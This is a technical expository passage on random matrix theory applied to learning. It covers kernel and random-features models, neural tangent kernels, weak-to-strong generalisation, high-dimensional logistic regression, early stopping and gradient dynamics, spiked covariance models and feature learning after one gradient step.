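The effective penalty κ determines how much of each coefficient the model learns. Consider ReLU kernel regression in 100 dimensions without an explicit penalty. The kernel spreads a variance of c₁² = 0.25 over the 100 linear directions, so each has an eigenvalue of 0.0025. It spreads c₂² ≈ 0.08 over the 5050 quadratic directions, so each has an eigenvalue of about 0.000016. With n = 300, setting the effective dimension equal to n gives κ ≈ 0.0004. The model learns a fraction s/(s + κ) of the coefficient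 for a direction with eigenvalue s, which is 86% for a linear direction and 4% for a quadratic one. With 30,000 examples, κ is about 0.00000045 and the model learns 97% of each quadratic coefficient.

The count does not limit every learning method. The target x₁x₂ has only one non-zero quadratic coefficient, so a method designed for sparse targets could learn it with far fewer than d² examples. Random features and kernels of this type treat all input directions alike, so they have to estimate every coefficient of a given degree at once. A network with a trained first layer can avoid this restriction by aligning its weights with the directions the target depends on.

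Mei and Montanari recount a general rule proved by Behrooz Ghorbani and colleagues that if n lies well between d^k and d^(k+1) and p is unlimited, the model fits at most the degree-k polynomial part of its target. The same holds with n and p exchanged, so learning degree k requires both enough data and enough features. Learning the quadratic part requires both to be of order d², where the simple Gaussian replacement can fail.

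The activation's Hermite expansion must also include the degree of the component to be learned. ReLU has no odd Hermite terms beyond the linear one, so a model with ReLU features cannot learn a cubic component from any amount of data. Tanh features cannot learn a quadratic component because tanh has only odd terms. Adding a generic constant to the activation's input brings in the missing degrees.

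### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

The theory also applies to networks that train all their layers, provided their weights barely move. For small changes in the weights W from their initial values W₀,

f(x; W) ≈ f(x; W₀) + ∇f(x; W₀)·(W − W₀),

where ∇f is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. The right-hand side is a linear model with these derivatives as its features. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the derivative vectors for two inputs. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, under a standard initialisation, this kernel stays fixed during training as the width goes to infinity. Gradient descent on the network then gives the same predictions as gradient descent in kernel regression.

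For a network with p hidden units, the kernel is a sum of two parts, one for each layer's weights. The output-layer part is the random features kernel from before, built from p derivatives, and the first-layer part is built from pd derivatives. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, point out that these parts reach full rank at different widths. The first-layer part does so when pd is about n, where the network has roughly as many parameters as examples. The output-layer part does so when p is about n, where the network has about nd parameters, which is of order n² in the proportional regime.

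Test error can peak near both points, which gives triple descent as model size grows. Adlam and Pennington also observed this in finite networks trained by gradient descent. Test error may therefore peak a second time as a network grows, even if the network already has many more parameters than examples.

The approximation leaves out feature learning because it fixes the derivatives at their initial values. It also requires a width much larger than n, and Adlam and Pennington warn that their kernel formula may not describe a trained network whose width is comparable to n. Even where the approximation holds, the coefficient count still applies, because the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights depends only on the lengths and inner products of the inputs. It too treats all directions alike, so it learns only a linear function when n is proportional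 to d. Neural tangent kernels can still be useful predictors, and Adlam and Pennington cite experiments in which these kernels were competitive with trained networks on small datasets.

### When a student outperforms its teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model trained only on a weaker model's outputs predicts more accurately than the weaker one. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the term in work published in 2024. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) calculated how large the improvement can be when both models use random features.

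The teacher has p features and trains on the true labels with unlimited data, so its only source of error is its limited width. The student is infinitely wide, and its output weights start at zero. It trains by gradient descent on the teacher's predictions, again with unlimited data, and stops at a chosen time. The inputs and first-layer directions are uniform on a sphere, and the main results use ReLU.

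Suppose the target has variance 1 and consists of a single polynomial component of degree k, and let e be the teacher's squared error. The teacher's prediction, averaged over its random features, is (1 − e) times the target, and this shrinkage contributes e² to the error. The remaining e − e² is variance from the random draw of features. If e = 0.05, shrinkage accounts for 0.0025 and variance for 0.0475. Most of this variance lies in polynomials of higher degree than the target, near the limit of what p features can represent.

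Gradient descent learns a component of degree k in a time of order d^(k+1), so the student learns the target before most of the teacher's variance. If training stops between those two points, the student's error is of order e², where e is the teacher's error. If training runs too long, the student fits the teacher's mistakes too and ends with the same error as the teacher. For a quadratic target and a teacher with d³ features, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the early-stopped student's is of order 1/d². Oliveira and Paquette also derive a lower bound of e² for any activation and any target of variance 1, so a quadratic improvement is the best possible.

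These results describe deterministic equivalents. Extending them to the actual networks requires a Gaussian universality assumption that Oliveira and Paquette do not prove. Simulations with d = 8, 16 and 28 matched the formulas closely. Marko Medvedev and colleagues had proved an improvement in 2025 without this assumption, but for a degree-k target their bound guarantees one only when p grows faster than d^(2k), while Oliveira and Paquette need it to grow faster than d^k.

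The student cannot recover what the teacher could not represent. Suppose the teacher has d³ features and the target is mostly quadratic, with a degree-four component whose share is of order 1/d. The teacher misses nearly all of that component, so its error is of order 1/d, and so is the student's at every stopping time.

A student may not improve quadratically on its teacher, even when the teacher can represent the whole target. With d⁵ features and a degree-four share of order d⁻⁵, the teacher's error is of order d⁻³. The student must train long enough to learn the small degree-four component, and by then it has also copied some of the teacher's variance. The student's best error is therefore of order d⁻⁵, not the d⁻⁶ of a quadratic improvement.

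## What does the theory predict for logistic regression and other non-squared losses?

Ridge regression has an explicit formula for its weights, so its test error reduces to traces and bilinear forms of the resolvent. Most other losses have no such formula. Logistic regression, the standard model for two-class labels, estimates the probability that y = 1 rather than −1 as 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)), so w·x is the estimated log-odds. The maximum-likelihood weights minimise the average of log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the training set and have to be computed iteratively.

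Both methods minimise an objective of the form

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w·xᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ℓᵢ(z) is the loss on example i when the model outputs z. Ridge regression has ℓᵢ(z) = (yᵢ − z)²/2. For other smooth convex losses, the curvature of the objective takes the place of Σ̂ + λI:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ″(ŵ·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI.

The factor ℓᵢ″ depends on ŵ, and therefore on every training example. The terms of H are no longer independent, so the deterministic equivalents for ridge regression do not apply to H. Even a good approximation to H⁻¹ would not give ŵ, because the gradient also depends on the fitted output at every example.

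### Training as a small step for each example

Deleting one example still works. Take Σ = I, and let ŵ₋ᵢ be the weights trained without example i. That example would then get the test score uᵢ = ŵ₋ᵢ·xᵢ. Adding it to the training set moves the weights by approximately −H₋ᵢ⁻¹xᵢℓᵢ′(zᵢ)/n, where zᵢ = ŵ·xᵢ is its fitted score. Multiplying by xᵢ gives

zᵢ = uᵢ − cℓᵢ′(zᵢ), with c ≈ tr[H⁻¹]/n for every i.

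The solution is the proximal operator of the loss, prox(u), defined as the z that minimises cℓ(z) + (z − u)²/2. A larger effective step c allows z to move further from u to lower the loss. For squared loss, c equals the earlier δ, and the residual is divided by 1 + c. For absolute error |y − z|, the score moves a distance c from u towards y, or stops at y if that is closer.

*A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) calculates c = 0.96 for one logistic regression problem with d/n = 0.1. With this c, if a model trained without some example gives its correct label a probability of 50%, adding the example to the training set raises that probability to about 60%.

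### The fixed-point equations

Split the trained weights into αw* plus a noise part of length τ. The overlap α measures how much of the true weight vector the model recovers, with α = 1 meaning no systematic shrinkage or inflation. For a Gaussian input, the true score w*·x is rG and the test score is

u = αrG + τZ,

where G and Z are independent standard normal numbers and r = ‖w*‖. Without a penalty, the three unknowns α, τ and c solve

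E[G ℓ′(z)] = 0,

E[c²ℓ′(z)²] = γτ²,

E[cℓ″(z)/(1 + cℓ″(z))] = γ,

where z = prox(u) and the averages run over G, Z and the label.

The first equation sets the gradient along w* to zero. The second determines the length of the noise part. Each coordinate of the noise part is a sum of n small terms, one per example, and the equation adds the variances of these terms over all d coordinates. The third equation follows from taking the trace of HH⁻¹ = I.

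As a check, for squared loss the third equation becomes c/(1 + c) = γ, and the second becomes γ²(σ² + τ²) = γτ². The solution is τ² = σ²γ/(1 − γ), which is the excess test error of least squares. *The Impact of Regularization on High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Salehi, Abbasi and Hassibi, 2019) extends the logistic case to ridge and other convex penalties.

### Three ways to prove the equations

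El Karoui, Derek Bean and colleagues first derived such equations for regression by a heuristic leave-one-out argument. Two proofs followed within weeks of each other in 2013. El Karoui's *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators* (2013) made the original argument rigorous. He deletes one example to get the proximal equation, then one input coordinate to get the size of the noise part. He uses a ridge penalty to keep the smallest eigenvalue of H away from zero, then lets the penalty vanish under extra conditions on the loss.

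Donoho and Montanari (2013), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, used approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that resembles gradient descent. Its residuals include an extra term remembered from the previous step:

residual = y − Xw + (previous residual − its prox).

This term cancels correlations that build up because every step reuses the same data. The residuals then behave like the label noise plus independent Gaussian noise, whose variance follows a recursion called state evolution. The recursion converges to a solution of the fixed-point equations, and the algorithm converges to the trained weights. In an example with n = 1000, d = 200 and 5% outliers, the algorithm closely matched the output of a standard solver within 20 iterations. Donoho and Montanari say the extra noise arises because errors in all the other weights disturb the estimate of each one.

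The convex Gaussian min-max theorem avoids following an algorithm. Introducing an auxiliary vector v turns training into a minimisation over w and a maximisation over v, in which the input matrix appears only as vᵀXw. The theorem allows this term to be replaced by

‖w‖ g·v + ‖v‖ h·w,

where g and h are independent Gaussian vectors with n and d entries. If the optimum of the simpler problem concentrates, the original has the same limit. The simpler problem depends on w mainly through its overlap with w* and the length of the rest, so it reduces to an optimisation over a few numbers. *Precise Error Analysis of Regularized M-estimators in High-dimensions* (2016) develops this method for regression with general convex losses and penalties.

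The methods must give the same error because they describe the same minimiser. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* explains that setting the derivatives of the min-max theorem's reduced problem to zero often gives the same equations as the other two methods, up to a change of variables.

### How far logistic regression misleads

In classical theory, maximum-likelihood estimates are nearly unbiased, and textbooks often give five or ten examples per dimension as enough. Sur and Candès tested this with n = 4000, d = 800 and true log-odds with variance r² = 5. The fixed-point equations give α = 1.499, so the estimated effects should be about 50% too large. The simulated estimates are centred on 1.499 times the true effects, as predicted.

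The noise is also larger than classical theory predicts. For a coordinate with no effect, the classical standard deviation is 2.66 in the paper's units, while the simulated value is about 4.75 and the high-dimensional theory gives 4.744. For a typical such coordinate, the standard errors reported by R stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 simulated datasets. As a result, the usual likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level gives a false positive 10.77% of the time. At the 0.01% level, the rate is 0.136%, almost 14 times the nominal rate, which matters in studies that test thousands of variables.

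The inflation makes predicted probabilities too extreme. For people whose true probability of a disease is 90%, a log-odds of 2.2, the predicted log-odds are centred on 3.3, which corresponds to 96%, with a standard deviation of √γ × 4.744 ≈ 2.1. About a third of them get a prediction below 76% or above 99.6%. The inflation does not change predicted labels, because multiplying all the weights by 1.5 leaves the sign of the score unchanged.

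The proximal step helps explain the inflation. Training pushes each example's score towards its label, so the model looks more reliable on the training set than on new inputs, and larger weights increase the likelihood. Linear regression doesn't have this bias, because adding a vector to w* changes the labels accordingly and adds the same vector to the fitted weights.

More data reduces the inflation gradually, and at d/n = 0.1 the estimates are still 17% too large. The theoretical limit is already accurate at moderate sizes. With d = 200 and n = 2000, the simulated inflation is 1.1703 and the theoretical value is 1.1678.

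### When the estimate does not exist

If some w classifies every training example correctly, multiplying it by a larger number always lowers the logistic loss. The weights then grow without limit and no maximum-likelihood estimate exists. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved that for Gaussian inputs and balanced classes this happens above a sharp threshold,

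γ = min over t of E[max(0, tV − Z)²],

where V = yG and Z is an independent standard normal number.

Suppose the labels are fair coin flips independent of the inputs. Then V is also standard normal, and tV − Z is symmetric with variance 1 + t². The mean square of its positive part is therefore (1 + t²)/2, which is smallest at t = 0, so the threshold is d/n = 1/2. With fewer than two examples per dimension, a linear model can almost always separate random labels.

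Thomas Cover had derived the result for this case in the 1960s by counting. For n points in general position, the chance of separation equals the chance of fewer than d heads in n − 1 fair coin tosses. It is exactly one half at n = 2d. With n = 1000, it rises from about 0.1% at d = 450 to 99.9% at d = 550. The interpolation threshold for classification is therefore d = n/2, which is lower than the regression threshold of d = n because each output only needs the right sign.

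Real signal makes the classes easier to separate, which lowers the threshold. At r² = 5, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.33, so the estimate exists only with at least three examples per dimension. Imbalanced classes also lower the threshold. If 90% of labels are the same and the inputs carry no signal, the threshold for a model with an intercept is 0.255. In Candès and Sur's simulations with n = 4000, the estimate existed in every trial where the ratio of dimensions to examples was below 0.24 and in none where it was above 0.28. With a ridge penalty, the estimate always exists, because the penalty keeps the weights from growing without limit.

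The threshold also helps correct the estimates. The fixed-point equations depend on w* only through r, which the analyst doesn't know. Sur and Candès draw smaller and smaller subsamples until the data become separable, then read r off the threshold curve. On one dataset with a true inflation of 1.499, the resulting estimate was 1.511. Dividing the weights by this estimate recentres the predictions but doesn't remove the noise. In the disease example, the log-odds still have a standard deviation of 1.4. *SLOE* (2021) offers a faster correction.

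### The best loss depends on d/n

In classical robust regression, the best loss is the negative log density of the label noise. For double-exponential noise, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, the best loss is absolute error, and its excess error is half that of least squares when d is fixed and n is large.

El Karoui, Bean and colleagues found that this advice fails in the proportional regime. Bean (2013), in *High-dimensional regression*, compares absolute error with least squares as d/n grows. Solving the fixed-point equations for double-exponential noise of variance 2 gives these excess test errors:

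| γ = d/n | Least squares | Absolute error | Best convex loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.82 |

Above d/n ≈ 0.3, least squares beats maximum likelihood even though the noise distribution is known exactly.

The reason is that the residuals contain more than the label noise ε. Before the proximal step, an example's residual is v = ε + τZ, where τZ comes from the error in the weights. Let I(v) be the Fisher information of v, which measures how precisely one can locate its distribution. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the second and third fixed-point equations gives τ²I(v) ≥ γ, as in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*. No convex loss can beat this bound without a penalty. The same paper derives a simpler bound, that the error is at least 1/(1 − γ) times the classical optimum.

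When the log density of ε is concave, some loss reaches the first bound. Its proximal operator returns the expected value of ε given v, which is the best guess of the label noise from the held-out residual. When γ is small, v is mostly label noise and the best loss is close to absolute error. As γ grows, its Gaussian part dominates and the best loss approaches squared error. Advani and Ganguli, in *An equivalence between high dimensional Bayes optimal inference and M-estimation*, derive these losses from a general link with Bayesian inference. Using them requires the noise distribution, which is seldom known.

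### Where the proofs use Gaussian inputs

As in ridge regression, using a single effective step c for all examples does not require Gaussian inputs. The part of El Karoui's argument that deletes one example allows dependent coordinates if they satisfy a concentration condition. The part that deletes one coordinate requires the coordinates to be independent and identically distributed, but not Gaussian.

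The assumption that the test score is normal is more restrictive. For Gaussian inputs, ŵ₋ᵢ·xᵢ is exactly normal once ŵ₋ᵢ is fixed. For other inputs, it is approximately normal only if many coordinates contribute and none dominates. Logistic regression needs a stronger assumption, because its equations use the joint distribution of the test score and the true score w*·x.

The other proofs rely more directly on Gaussian inputs. Donoho and Montanari assume independent Gaussian entries. The min-max theorem compares Gaussian matrices with Gaussian vectors, although *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown* extends the theorem heuristically. Candès and Sur rotate the inputs so that the label depends on one coordinate and is independent of the rest, which works because rotating a standard Gaussian vector does not change its distribution. Their threshold holds for any invertible Σ, since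 an invertible linear map does not change whether data are separable. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the threshold to elliptical inputs, which include Gaussian vectors multiplied by a random length.

Sur and Candès also simulated inputs that resemble genetic data, with independent coordinates taking the values 0, 1 and 2 before standardisation. The predicted inflation of 1.499 and the corrected p-values were still accurate.

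## What does the theory say about gradient training and learned features?

The formulas so far describe the weights that minimise the training objective. Gradient descent only approaches those weights, and practitioners often stop it early. For linear regression, random matrix theory gives the test error throughout training. For networks that also train their first layer, it gives exact results about the early steps, which are enough to show how a network can learn functions that a model with fixed features cannot.

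### Each direction learns at its own speed

Suppose gradient descent starts at w = 0 and minimises half the mean squared training error with step size η. After k steps, the elapsed time is t = kη. As the steps shrink, the path becomes gradient flow:

dw/dt = Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n.

This equation separates along the eigenvectors of Σ̂. In a direction with eigenvalue ℓ, the weight at time t is 1 − e^(−ℓt) times its least-squares value. If ℓ = 0, the weight stays at zero, so for d > n the flow converges to the minimum-norm solution.

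A direction with eigenvalue ℓ takes time of about 1/ℓ to learn. With identity covariance and γ < 1, the smallest eigenvalue is close to (1 − √γ)², so the slowest direction takes about 1/(1 − √γ)², which is about 12 at γ = 0.5 and 380 at γ = 0.9. The fastest direction takes about 0.3 in both cases. Gradient descent diverges if the step size η exceeds 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so learning the slowest direction at γ = 0.9 takes at least 720 steps.

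The slow directions are also the ones where least squares fits the most noise, with variance σ²/(nℓ). Stopping early leaves most of that noise out. For Σ = I, the excess test error at time t is

r² E[e^(−2ℓt)] + σ²γ E[(1 − e^(−ℓt))²/ℓ],

where E averages ℓ over the Marchenko-Pastur law. The first term is signal that the model has not yet learned, and the second is noise that it has fitted. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, derive this limit and its counterpart for general Σ.

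The table shows the formula's values at γ = 1, with r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25. The last column gives the error of ridge regression with penalty λ = 1/t.

| Time t | Signal not yet learned | Noise fitted | Excess test error | Ridge with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.386 | 0.064 | 0.450 | 0.490 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.125 | 0.403 | 0.417 |
| 4 | 0.198 | 0.217 | 0.415 | 0.390 |
| 8 | 0.140 | 0.350 | 0.491 | 0.419 |
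| 16 | 0.099 | 0.542 | 0.641 | 0.511 |
| 32 | 0.070 | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.678 |

The lowest error is 0.400, at t ≈ 2.5, compared with 0.390 for the best ridge penalty. Without early stopping, the error at γ = 1 grows without limit, roughly as √t. The double descent peak therefore forms slowly and may not appear in a moderately long training run.

### Early stopping as a ridge penalty

Ridge regression also shrinks each least-squares weight, by the factor ℓ/(ℓ + λ). With λ = 1/t this becomes ℓt/(1 + ℓt), which resembles gradient flow's factor, 1 − e^(−ℓt). At ℓt = 0.1 both factors are about 0.09. At ℓt = 1 they are 0.50 for ridge and 0.63 for gradient flow, and at ℓt = 5 they are 0.83 and 0.99, so gradient flow separates learned from unlearned directions more sharply. Ali and colleagues show that gradient flow is exactly ridge regression with a different penalty for each direction, ℓ/(e^(ℓt)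 − 1), which is close to 1/t in the slow directions and close to zero in the fast ones.

Comparing the two factors also bounds gradient flow's error relative to ridge's. Gradient flow always leaves a smaller fraction of the signal unlearned, and its factor is at most 1.30 times ridge's, so the noise part of its error is at most 1.30² = 1.69 times ridge's. Ali and colleagues conclude that the error of gradient flow's weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t, for any training inputs and any true weights. They prove the same bound for test error averaged over the direction of w*. If both methods use their best setting, gradient flow's average error is between 1 and 1.22 times ridge's.

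In practice the two methods' errors are usually closer. In a simulation with n = 500, d = 1000 and r² = σ² = 1, their lowest errors differed by 0.4%. When Ali and colleagues matched the methods by the length of their weight vectors instead of by λ = 1/t, the errors stayed within 0.5% of each other along the whole path.

The same approach works for random features models. Cauchy's integral formula expresses the matrix e^(−tΣ̂) through resolvents, which have deterministic equivalents. Bodin and Macris used this in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* to calculate the test error over time. When the number of features p is near n, the error falls to a minimum at a time between about 1 and 10, and later rises to the double descent peak. In models with peaks at both n = d and p = n, the n = d peak seems to form earlier, as d'Ascoli and colleagues had seen in trained networks. Some settings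 also produce double descent in training time, where the error falls, rises in a long bump and falls again. Bodin and Macris assume without proof that the random quantities in their formulas concentrate, but simulations agree with the results.

### When training to the end is best

Early stopping adds a penalty, so it cannot help a model whose built-in penalty is already large enough. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, work out when this happens for kernel regression. In their data, a fraction ε of the training labels are ±1 with equal probability, and the rest are the sign of a linear function of the inputs. As with very wide random features models, training to convergence is equivalent to ridge regression on the raw inputs with penalty γb, where b is the ratio of the kernel's nonlinear part to its linear part.

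The formulas imply that the best b is 1/a² − 1, with a = (1 − ε)√(2/π). If b is smaller, the test error reaches a minimum and then rises, so early stopping helps. If b is larger, the error falls until convergence but ends above the lowest achievable error. At the best b, the converged model has a lower error than any other kernel in the family at any stopping time, even though it has fitted every random label. When 20% of labels are random (ε = 0.2), the best b is about 1.45. The ReLU kernel has b ≈ 0.36, so it needs early stopping.

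The calculation was motivated by an experiment in which Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks on photographs of 2800 cats and 2800 dogs, plus 1400 cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the car labels. Larger, deeper convolutional networks performed best after they had fitted all the car labels, and barely deteriorated afterwards. The kernel theory shows that this behaviour is possible, but it does not explain how training would give a network the right balance between its linear and nonlinear parts.

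### Stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights from one example, or a few, at a time. If it uses each example once, its exact error takes only a few lines to derive. Let Σ = I, let the step size be η/d, and let E be the current excess test error. A step towards w* lowers E by 2ηE/d on average. The step also has a random part, whose squared length averages η²(E + σ²)/d because ‖x‖² is close to d. The net change per example is

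−(η/d) [(2 − η)E − ησ²].

Over a number of steps proportional to d, the random fluctuations average out and E follows a fixed curve. It decays exponentially towards ησ²/(2 − η) if η is below 2 and diverges if η exceeds 2. With n = 2d examples, η = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the final error is 0.35, compared with 0.25 for least squares. Lowering η at the ideal rate during training reduces the final error to 0.27. For other covariances, the error follows a system of equations, one for each eigenvalue of Σ, coupled through the total error.

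When training reuses examples, the noise of each step depends on the current training loss, and later steps damp that noise at rates that depend on the sample eigenvalues. The loss therefore depends on its own past values through an integral equation. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) credits the exact dynamics for data with unequal variances to Courtney Paquette and colleagues and to Elizabeth Collins-Woodfin and colleagues. The equations from Collins-Woodfin and colleagues also cover models such as logistic regression and targets that depend on a few directions of the input.

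### When a signal is visible in the spectrum

A network that learns features changes its weight matrix in a few particular directions. Random matrix theory describes such changes with spiked models, which add a low-dimensional signal to a random matrix. The simplest example is a covariance of I + θvvᵀ, where the variance is 1 + θ along the unit vector v and 1 in every direction orthogonal to v.

The deterministic equivalent R̄ = (κ/λ)(Σ + κI)⁻¹ predicts what the sample shows. The resolvent of Σ̂ becomes infinite when −λ equals a sample eigenvalue. For an eigenvalue that comes from v, this requires κ = −(1 + θ), and the fixed-point equation for κ then gives

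top sample eigenvalue = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ).

As θ decreases to √γ, this value falls to (1 + √γ)², the upper edge of the Marchenko-Pastur law. For θ below √γ, no separate eigenvalue exists. The size of the singularity in R̄ gives the squared overlap between the top sample eigenvector and v:

(1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ).

Below the threshold, the overlap tends to zero. This change is called the BBP transition, after Jinho Baik, Gérard Ben Arous and Sandrine Péché, who established it in 2005.

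When γ = 0.5 and θ = 2, the spike is visible because θ exceeds the threshold of 0.71. The top sample eigenvalue is 3.75, above both the true variance of 3 and the bulk edge of 2.91, and the squared overlap is 0.70. With θ = 0.6, which is below the threshold, principal component analysis essentially fails to find v, even though v has 60% more variance than any other direction. In general, detecting v this way takes more than d/θ² examples, which for θ = 0.1 means more than 100 per dimension.

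### Spikes that appear and then vanish

Coeurdoux and colleagues found that a spike in a weight matrix can exist for only part of training. Their linear model has a d-by-d weight matrix that maps each input to d targets. The true matrix has rank one and an adjustable strength, and the targets contain noise. Half of the input directions have variance 1 and the other half have variance 0.01, so gradient flow takes a time of about 1 to learn the first half and about 100 to learn the second.

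The fast directions reveal the signal early, and an eigenvalue aligned with it leaves the bulk. The slow directions then fit noise, which their small variance amplifies tenfold, and the bulk widens. With n = d and a signal strength of 6, the bulk eventually absorbs that eigenvalue. A stronger signal can stay visible permanently, while one below 1.69 never appears, however long training runs. With d/100 examples, the minimum strength for the signal to appear rises to about 41. If all input directions have nearly the same variance, there is no range of strengths at which the signal is visible only temporarily.

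Coeurdoux and colleagues derive exact equations for the bulk and the position of the spike. Based on numerical evidence, they conjecture that a spike is either absent, permanent or temporary, and cannot come and go repeatedly. Temporary spikes also appeared when they trained a two-layer tanh network on the same data. In a small self-attention model, temporary spikes appeared in only one of the three weight matrices. Another matrix had spikes that were perpendicular to the true signal, so finding a spike does not prove that the model has learned its target.

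### What one gradient step adds

A spike also explains how a nonlinear network starts to learn features. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) start from a two-layer network with random weights, take one gradient step on the first layer, and then fit the output layer by ridge regression on fresh data. The number of examples n, the dimension d and the number of neurons p grow in proportion. Without the gradient step, this would be a random features model, which in this regime can learn only the linear part of its target.

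At the start of training, the network's output is close to zero, so the gradient for neuron j is approximately the average of yᵢ aⱼ φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ over the examples, where aⱼ is the neuron's output weight. Replacing φ′ by its mean, c₁, gives c₁aⱼXᵀy/n, which is a multiple of the same vector, Xᵀy, for every neuron. The remainders differ from neuron to neuron, and the matrix they form has an operator norm smaller by a factor of about √n. The first step therefore adds a nearly rank-one matrix to the random initial weights.

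The shared direction, Xᵀy/n, is a noisy estimate of the linear part of the target. If that part is μβ·x, with β of length 1, the estimate has squared length μ² + γE[y²], where the second term is sampling noise. The updated weight matrix has a visible spike when

ηc₁ √(μ² + γE[y²]) > (p/d)^(1/4).

For tanh neurons with p = d and n = 4d, and a noiseless target with variance 1, half of it from its linear part, the spike appears when η exceeds about 1.9. At η = 4, its squared overlap with β is 0.52. Larger steps can raise this to at most 0.67, because the rest of the error comes from the finite sample.

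What the network can learn depends on how η scales with p. Ba and colleagues distinguish two cases:

| Step size η | Change in the weights | What the output layer can then learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed as p grows | A spike in the matrix, but little change to any one neuron | The linear part of the target, more accurately than before |
| Of order √p | Each neuron moves about as far as its initial length | Some nonlinear targets, if n/d is large enough |

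With a fixed step size, the features still behave like a linear part plus Gaussian noise. Ba and colleagues prove this for odd activations, such as tanh, and any fixed number of steps. One step improves on the initial random features if both the target and the activation have a linear part, but the result cannot beat the best linear model. The improvement vanishes for very wide networks, where the initial features already work well for learning linear functions.

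After a step of order √p, neuron j computes roughly φ(κⱼβ·x + zⱼ), where κⱼ is proportional to aⱼ and zⱼ is the neuron's original random input. The output layer can average many neurons with similar κⱼ, which removes the randomness of zⱼ and leaves a smooth nonlinear function of β·x. If the activation and the target are both the error function erf, neurons with κⱼ = √3 average to exactly the target. Ba and colleagues prove that the test error is then of order d/n, once n/d exceeds an unspecified constant. The guarantee covers only certain pairs of activation and target, and others may need more than one step.

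Later work covered step sizes between these two. Expanding φ in powers of the update shows that the term of degree k adds a spike of relative size η^k p^((1−k)/2). A quadratic spike appears once η grows faster than p^(1/4), and a cubic one once η grows faster than p^(1/3). Behrad Moniri and colleagues proved that these extra spikes carry polynomial features of the corresponding degree. For a network with p = 10,000 neurons, p^(1/4) is 10, p^(1/3) is about 22, and √p is 100.

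### Depth and structure in the inputs

The inputs in these one-step results have identity covariance. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, give the inputs extra variance along one direction, v, and allow any number of layers, but drop the nonlinearity. They take the width to infinity first, apply one gradient step to all layers, and then study kernel ridge regression on the features of a chosen layer, with more dimensions than examples.

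The step adds a rank-one spike to the matrix of inner products between training examples at every layer. Its strength at layer m is proportional to η²m(m + 1)(2m + 1)/6, so the spike is 14 times as strong at the third layer as at the first. Ridge regression on the new features multiplies the original ridge predictions by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of the shrinkage from the penalty but amplifies noise. Without a penalty, the constant is 1, so the step doesn't change the predictions.

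Whether this rescaling helps depends on the data. If the inputs have no special direction, or if the target does not depend on it, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that no step size beats a well-tuned ridge penalty on the original inputs. For a very strong spike, the step can help if ρ² > σ²/(γ − 1)², where ρ is the component of the true weight vector along v and σ² is the noise variance. At γ = 5, ρ² must exceed σ²/16. Simulations with d = 5000 and n = 1000 agree with the formulas.

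### Directions that the first steps cannot find

One gradient step finds β because the labels are correlated with β·x. If y = (w*·x)², the labels are uncorrelated with w*·x, since w* and −w* give the same labels. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, call directions like w* hard. They study two-layer networks whose first layer is trained by gradient descent on the full training set, with n proportional to d and a fixed number of neurons. They prove that after any fixed number of steps, the weights remain nearly perpendicular to every hard direction.

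The network may still find these directions later. After the first steps the gradient becomes small, and further progress depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian marks a direction in which the loss curves downwards, so training can escape along it. For a single neuron, the Hessian has the form

(1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which is a sample covariance matrix with a weight gᵢ for each example. These weights depend on the training data through all the previous steps, which makes the analysis difficult. Montanari and Wang prove that the Hessian nevertheless has a BBP transition. Above a certain ratio of n to d, it has a separate negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions. Below that ratio, it has no such eigenvector.

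The predicted threshold is n/d ≈ 6.0 for y = (w*·x)² and one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. It is about 3.6 for another activation that is nearly quadratic around zero. In simulations with d between 1000 and 4000, the success rate rose sharply near both values. Fixed features that treat all directions alike would need around d²/2 examples for the same target. At d = 1000, that is 500,000 examples, compared with about 6000 for the GeLU neuron.

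Gradient descent is still far from the best method. A spectral algorithm, which takes an eigenvector of a similar matrix with ideally chosen weights gᵢ, needs only n/d > 1/2. The Hessian's weights, which come from the loss, the activation and the earlier steps, are not ideal. In the GeLU example, the neuron only overfits during the first ten steps, and the threshold rises from 4.35 at initialisation to 5.85. Starting the same neuron from the spectral algorithm's estimate cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about five.

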